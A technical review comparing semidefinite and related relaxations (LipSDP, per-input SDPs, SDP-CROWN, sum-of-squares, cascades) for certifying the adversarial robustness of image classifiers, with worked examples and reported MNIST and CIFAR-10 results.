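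That evidence does show how much tightness the faster methods give up. The gap between ECLipsE's bounds and LipSDP's grows with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* describes the two as nearly equally tight, which is roughly right for shallow networks. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments on random networks, ECLipsE's bounds were 20% to 40% larger than LipSDP's with five layers and four to nine times as large with 25. For 70 layers of 60 units, ECLipsE gave a bound of 9,118, while an exact layer-by-layer version of LipSDP gave 201. Both are far smaller than the product of norms, 7 × 10¹³, which may be why the difference between them gets little attention. The exact version is hard to run on wider networks, though. With 80 units per layer, it finished within the one-hour limit only for the 30-layer network.

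Stopping an optimisation early can loosen a bound even more. On a random network with 25 layers of 40 units, the eigenvalue method of Wang, Hu and colleagues returned a bound of 24,095, barely below the product of 24,404. LipSDP's bound was 2.1. In principle the two methods have the same optimum, so nearly all of this difference comes from the solver, not the relaxation.

### Does training for a small constant tighten the bound?

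Penalising the bound during training should make it tighter, because a network usually has many sets of weights that compute almost the same function, and the penalty favours those with a small bound. Kuang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case, a stack of square linear layers that together compute the identity. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, and the product of norms reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when every layer stretches all directions equally. Minimising the product therefore makes the bound exact without changing the function.

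There are few direct measurements for networks with activations. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson in which the product became tight during training that penalised it. They also report that ordinary training with an adaptive optimiser can make the product, after the best rescaling of hidden units, almost as small as the SDP bounds. These are all upper bounds, so they could be close to each other and still be well above the true constant.

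An autoencoder experiment by Kuang and colleagues suggests that the bounds on ReLU networks keep some slack even under a penalty. An autoencoder compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. They limited the product of norms to 1, measuring distances in a norm learned along with the network. Perfect reconstruction requires a true constant of at least 1, so a network whose true constant is well below the certified limit of 1 must reconstruct badly. When each image was compressed to 128 numbers, the ReLU network's squared error was 40% higher than that of PCA, which is linear and has a constant of exactly 1. The same training method with cosine and sine activations gave an error 21% lower than PCA's. Slack in the ReLU network's bound would explain the difference, but the ReLU network may instead have been harder to optimise.

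The penalty also has to act on the bound itself. Xu and Sivaranjani's derivative penalty made the network smoother near the data, with smaller local bounds and fewer successful attacks than ordinary training at every radius tested. But the network's product of norms was still 236, almost nine times that of the ordinarily trained network in Kuang and colleagues' rescaling experiment. Penalising the SDP bound may also leave some slack. In Raghunathan and colleagues' 2018 experiment, the certified error was still more than twice the error under the strongest attack.

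## How do these bounds compare with relaxations built for a single input?

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold even where the network is steepest, whereas a per-input verifier only has to cover the permitted perturbations of one image. The verifier's bound can be much tighter, but it has to be recomputed for every image. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) applied such a verifier to the digit classifier they had trained against their global SDP certificate. The certified error at ε = 0.1 fell from 35% to 20%, with about 25 minutes of computation per image.

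### The ReLU as a quadratic constraint

Suppose a network has one hidden layer, and pixel j of the input image x may take any value from pⱼ to qⱼ. The hidden units receive s = Wx + b and output h = σ(s). For each wrong class, let u be its row of output weights minus the right class's row. The wrong class's score minus the right class's is then u·h plus the same difference in their output biases. If the maximum of this quantity over the permitted images is negative for every wrong class, no permitted perturbation changes the predicted class.

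Only the ReLU makes this problem non-convex. For a single unit, h = σ(s) is equivalent to three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h(h − s) = 0.

The equation forces h to be either 0 or s, and the inequalities pick the larger of the two. The range of a pixel is equivalent to (xⱼ − pⱼ)(xⱼ − qⱼ) ≤ 0, which rearranges to

xⱼ² ≤ (pⱼ + qⱼ)xⱼ − pⱼqⱼ.

Let v be the vector containing 1, the pixels and the hidden outputs, and let P = vvᵀ. The entries of P include every variable and every product of two variables, so all the conditions are linear in P. As with sign vectors, dropping the requirement that P has rank one leaves an SDP over PSD matrices whose top-left entry is 1. For 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, P has 1,285 rows.

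If every pixel ranges from −1 to 1, the pixel condition is xⱼ² ≤ 1, the same diagonal constraint as in the SDP for the infinity-to-2 norm. The per-input program adds the position of the image and the ReLU conditions.

Deeper networks need the same conditions at each layer. Raghunathan and colleagues also compute a range for each hidden unit by interval arithmetic and impose it in the same quadratic form as the pixel ranges. They report that the SDP left more than 90% of images uncertified without these extra constraints.

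### Units that share pixels

As before, the entries of P are inner products of vectors. Let e be the unit vector that stands for the number 1, so that the value of any variable is its vector's inner product with e. For one unit with input vector s and output vector h, the equation h·(h − s) = 0 puts h on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to s. The largest output the SDP allows is therefore

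e·h = ½(e·s + ‖s‖₂).

This is exactly the ReLU of e·s when s points along e. When s tilts away from e, its length exceeds the absolute value of e·s, so the output can be too large.

If a ReLU's input lies between −a and b, a linear program (LP) bounds its output from above by the straight line that rises from 0 at input −a to b at input b. For one unit on its own, this bound is at least as tight as the SDP's. With inputs from −1 to 3, for example, the LP allows an output of up to 0.75 at input 0, while the SDP allows up to 0.87.

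The SDP gives a tighter bound than the LP when several units share pixels. Raghunathan and colleagues give the example of maximising h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂), and both pixels lie between −ε and ε. The true maximum is 2ε. The LP caps each unit's output at ε plus half the unit's input, regardless of the other unit's output, so its bound is 3ε.

In the SDP, let d₁ and d₂ be the pixels' vectors, each of length at most ε. The objective is at most

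e·d₁ + ½(‖d₁ + d₂‖₂ + ‖d₁ − d₂‖₂).

The parallelogram law implies that the squares of the two lengths in brackets add up to at most 4ε², so the lengths add up to at most 2√2 · ε. The SDP's value is therefore (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε, attained when d₁ lies along e and d₂ is perpendicular to it. Both units' input vectors are formed from the same two vectors, so lengthening one input vector shortens the other.

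The gap between the LP and SDP bounds can grow with dimension. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network with m input pixels between −1 and 1 and n hidden units, where each hidden weight is randomly −1 or 1 and every output weight is 1. In the LP, all hidden units can output m/2 at the same time, so its value is at least mn/2. The SDP's value is at most of order n√m + m√n. When m = n, the LP is looser by a factor of order √n.

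In their proof, Raghunathan and colleagues add up hᵢ·hᵢ = hᵢ·sᵢ over the units and apply Cauchy–Schwarz to show that Σ‖hᵢ‖₂² is at most Σ‖sᵢ‖₂². The second sum is at most the squared SDP bound on ‖W‖∞→2, so the per-input SDP's value is at most ‖u‖₂ times the SDP bound on the norm. They use the weaker spectral bound from earlier, √m · ‖W‖2→2, which is enough here. With 784 pixels and 784 units, the LP gives at least 307,328 and the SDP at most about 43,900.

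### MNIST results from 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three networks that classify digits, none of which was trained using the new SDP. Two had 500 hidden units, and the third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify at ε = 0.1, with the error under a gradient attack for comparison.

| | Trained against the global SDP bound | Trained against an LP bound | Trained against attacks |
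|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Per-input LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Global SDP bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Error under attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |

The LP and global SDP bounds were useful only on networks trained against them. The LP is loose for every hidden unit that may switch, and for a typical image these made up 20% of the units in the network trained against the LP bound but 75% in the one trained against the global SDP bound. The per-input SDP gave the tightest certificate on all three networks, including the two trained against a competing bound.

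Some of the remaining gap may be real vulnerability. The attack left an average margin of 1.2 on images the SDP could not certify, compared with 4.5 on certified images, so a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of the uncertified ones.

Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake, working at the same time, certified lower errors on MNIST than the SDP did. Their exact search certified errors of 4.4% on a convolutional network trained against an LP bound and 7.2% on one trained against attacks. But on the network trained against the global SDP bound, their certified error was 30%, worse than the SDP's 20%.

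### When is the relaxation exact?

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) analyses a slightly different problem, that of finding the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. The usual attack problem is the limit of this one as ρ grows, because a half-space is a ball of infinite radius. The relaxation is exact when its only solution has rank one, which means all the vectors lie along e.

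For a single unit, the input vectors that satisfy the constraints fill part of a hyperboloid whose axis lies along e. The original input is on this axis, and the SDP finds the point of the region closest to it. The relaxation is exact if and only if that closest point is also on the axis.

For example, let the original input be −1 and the target output 1. With ρ = 0.4, the input has to rise to 0.6, a distance of 1.6, and the SDP gives the same value. With ρ = 0.75, the true distance is 1.25, but a point off the axis is closer, so the SDP gives 1.15. For this input and target, the relaxation is loose only when 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1.

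Zhang extends the result to a full hidden layer. The relaxation is exact for small enough ρ if the weight rows are linearly independent, every coordinate of the target is positive, and the unperturbed inputs to the units are not too far from the target.

Adding a second layer usually makes the relaxation inexact, even when the layer doesn't change the function. The functions σ(σ(x)) and σ(x) are identical, but the SDP for σ(σ(x)) has an extra vector for the intermediate value. In the example with ρ = 0.4, this lowers the bound from 1.6 to 1.43. With one layer, the output vector must lie in a ball around the target, and the ball's closest point to the origin is on the axis. With two layers, the intermediate vector only has to lie in a hyperboloid, which contains points off the axis that a smaller input change can reach.

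In Zhang's experiments on a convolutional digit classifier, the success rate reached 100% for one layer and was zero for two or more. For the usual attack problem, Zhang found that the relaxation was generally loose even with one layer, although it could be nearly tight.

### What does one solve cost?

In the worst case, an interior-point method for an SDP with N rows takes time of order N⁶ and memory of order N⁴. The matrix has about N²/2 distinct entries, and if there are about as many constraints, the solver must factorise a linear system of about N²/2 equations. For N = 1,285, storing that system would take 5.5 terabytes.

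The program above avoids the worst case because it has only 2,285 constraints. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that solving time grows roughly as the cube of the number of units. Doubling a network's width would then multiply the time by about 8, compared with 64 if it grew as N⁶.

First-order methods reduced the computation further. In 2020, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues solved the dual with a method whose memory use grows only linearly with the number of units. Because it works on the dual, it can certify an image even if stopped early. Zhang used the Burer–Monteiro factorization with only two columns, which suits problems whose solution has rank one. This solver took 15 to 60 minutes per problem on a network with two convolutional layers. According to Chiu and colleagues, SDP verifiers remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers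 and hardware acceleration.

### Deep networks can defeat the solver

In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that these SDPs can lack strict feasibility, a problem that faster hardware does not fix. An SDP is strictly feasible when some feasible P has only positive eigenvalues, and interior-point methods work reliably in that case. Without such a P, the primal and dual optima may differ, or the dual may approach its optimum only as its multipliers grow without limit.

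A single hidden unit that stays off for every permitted input is enough to cause the failure. If the verifier has an upper bound of 0 on the unit's output, the range constraint forces the corresponding diagonal entry of P to be 0, and because P is PSD, it then has a zero eigenvalue. One can delete such units beforehand, but finding all of them is about as hard as verifying the network exactly. Units with very small weights cause a milder version of the problem, because they keep a diagonal entry of P close to 0, and the smallest eigenvalue of P can't exceed that entry.

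Ueda and colleagues measured the effect on digit classifiers with 20 units per layer and images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels. For each network, they used 512-bit arithmetic to compute how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible P can be. The average was 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers or more, it was zero to within the solver's error, and most runs failed. The true value could be exactly zero or only tiny, since continuing the trend from six to eight layers would give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers, which is smaller than the error. An ordinary double-precision solver can fail in either case.

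On full-sized digits, a standard solver succeeded this often:

| Layers | Original SDP | ReLU equation relaxed by 0.01 | No ranges for hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Relaxing the ReLU equation loosened the bound considerably. Removing the ranges for hidden units had little effect on it, and Ueda and colleagues conclude that these constraints do more harm than good. That conflicts with the 2018 finding that the SDP certified almost nothing without them. However, Ueda and colleagues compared the bounds only on problems that every method had solved, which excluded the deepest networks. Their networks also had much narrower layers than the 2018 network. It would be safer to try the SDP with the ranges first and drop them only if the solver fails.

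They also argue that first-order methods should be affected more, because these methods do not use second-order information, but they did not test any. The SDP for the infinity-to-2 norm does not have this problem, because the identity matrix is always strictly feasible.

### SDP-CROWN

Most verifiers for large networks use linear bound propagation, which needs no matrix variable. The method works backwards from the margin between two classes and replaces each ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the unit's weight. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin on the permitted inputs, and its minimum is easy to compute.

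To choose the lines, the method needs a separate range for each unit, which suits ℓ∞ perturbations. For ℓ2 perturbations of size up to ρ, it has to enclose the ball of radius ρ in a box that extends ρ from the centre in each of the n coordinates. The corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so the bound can be too pessimistic by a factor of up to √n.

Chiu and colleagues keep the slopes of the lines but compute a better constant term from the ball itself. Let c be the weights on a layer's ReLU outputs and g the slopes. Suppose that the layer's input vector s lies within ρ of a centre ŝ. Then, for every λ > 0,

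cᵀσ(s) ≥ gᵀs − ½(λ(ρ² − ‖ŝ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λŝᵢ, gᵢ + λŝᵢ, 0).

The formula comes from an SDP relaxation, but one can also prove it with a single Lagrange multiplier λ > 0. Because ‖s − ŝ‖₂² ≤ ρ², adding (λ/2)(‖s − ŝ‖₂² − ρ²) to cᵀσ(s) − gᵀs never increases it. The sum then splits into one term per coordinate, and each term is quadratic on either side of zero. The smaller of the two minima for coordinate i is −φᵢ²/(2λ), apart from constants. Adding these minima over all coordinates gives the formula.

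For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives a constant term of −ρ‖φ‖₂, whereas ordinary bound propagation gives −ρ‖φ‖₁ for the same slopes. The constant term is therefore smaller in magnitude by a factor of ‖φ‖₁/‖φ‖₂, which is at most √n. Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger constant is valid for these slopes when the centre is zero.

One of their examples is a small network that computes

f(x) = −|σ(x₁) − σ(x₂)|

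for inputs within distance 1 of (1, 1). The true minimum is −√2 ≈ −1.41. Ordinary bound propagation lets both pixels range from 0 to 2 and returns −2, the value at the corner (2, 0), which lies outside the ball. In SDP-CROWN, the inputs to the second layer lie in a ball of radius 2 around zero, the slopes are −½ and −½, and the constant term is −2 · √½ = −√2. The bound is exact.

SDP-CROWN adds one number λ per layer, and gradient steps tune it together with the slopes. A full SDP needs about n² numbers for a layer of n units. But SDP-CROWN needs a ball for each layer's inputs, and Chiu and colleagues compute its radius by multiplying ρ by the spectral norms of the preceding layers, so the looseness of the product rule carries over to the deeper layers.

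All the test networks were retrained to have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, which keeps these balls small. The table gives the share of 200 test images that each method certified as correctly classified and robust, next to the share that were still classified correctly under an attack. α-CROWN is ordinary bound propagation with tuned slopes. The case-splitting methods extend it by checking the on and off cases separately for undecided units, for up to five minutes per image.

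| Network | Neurons | ρ | Survived attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Best case-splitting | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 41% | 29% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 0% | 3% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% |

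SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on the largest network, which has 2.47 million parameters. On the smallest network, a full SDP took about 18 minutes per image and certified 53% of the images, almost as many as survived the attack. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image on that network but was much less precise.

Much of the success comes from how the networks were trained. On the large MNIST network, the product of norms alone certifies 77% of images, and SDP-CROWN adds only 2.5 points. On one of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the product certifies 36.5%. LipSDP on the whole network gives a better global constant and certifies 38.5%, while SDP-CROWN certifies 42.5%.

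The perturbations are also small. An ℓ2 change of 8/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about a seventh of one brightness step, so the last row gives almost no information about robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. But the inequality for a layer only requires the layer's inputs to lie in a ball. Under ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, the inputs to the first hidden layer lie in a ball of radius ε‖W₁‖∞→2, so a certified bound on this norm could supply the radius. Chiu and colleagues did not test this combination.

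### Results from 2026

One way to tighten an SDP is to allow products of more variables. A sum-of-squares relaxation proves that an output stays below γ by writing γ minus the output as a sum of squared polynomials plus multiples of the constraints. At order 2, the polynomials in the proof have degree at most 4. For the network with 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, a full order-2 relaxation would need a matrix with 826,255 rows, so order 2 is practical only if the problem splits into small blocks.

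Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove that such a split relaxation can be exact. After they remove the units that cannot switch within the permitted range, each remaining unit may share pixels with at most one other, and the shared pixels must affect both units through the same weighted sum. Each unit must still be able to switch when the shared pixels are fixed, and the objective must depend on those pixels only through that sum. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) covered simpler cases, such as a single unit or a layer in which no two units share a pixel.

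An image classifier is far from meeting these conditions. In a fully connected layer with no zero weights, every unit uses every pixel, so fixing the shared pixels fixes the whole input. The theorem then applies only if at most one unit is undecided, and two linear programs, one with the unit on and one with it off, would solve that case exactly.

A more practical idea is to run faster verifiers first. An image is safe if any valid method certifies it, so Maleki and Adibi's *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) runs the LP on every image and the SDP only on those the LP fails to certify. On each of the two 500-unit networks from 2018, at ε = 0.1, the cascade certified 88% of the images, as many as the SDP alone. The average time per image fell from 329 minutes to 191 on the network trained against the global SDP bound and to 59 on the one trained against the LP bound. These reductions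 of 42% and 82% match the shares of images that the LP certified.

Solving the SDP with fewer constraints first saved more time. On one image, the reduced program gave bounds within 0.03% of the full SDP's and took 46% to 66% less time. With this change, the average times fell to 111 and 35 minutes.

### Which approach to use

At 25 minutes per image, the 2018 SDP would take about 174 days to check the 10,000 MNIST test images one after another, while computing the global constants for all 45 pairs of digits would take about 8 hours. The same constants also apply to images that arrive after deployment, with almost no further computation. A per-input verifier checks only the perturbation size it is given, so finding the certified radius takes several runs.

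Global constants also suit training better, because one penalty on the weights covers every image. A per-input SDP is worth the computation when only a few inputs need certificates, or when the network was not trained for certification. For ℓ2 perturbations of networks too large for a full SDP, SDP-CROWN is the better choice if the product of the layers' norms is small.

The two kinds of bound can also be combined by running SDP-CROWN only on the images that the product of norms fails to certify. On the large MNIST network, the product of norms took one second in total to compute and certified 77% of the images, which would leave 23% for SDP-CROWN at 88 seconds each.
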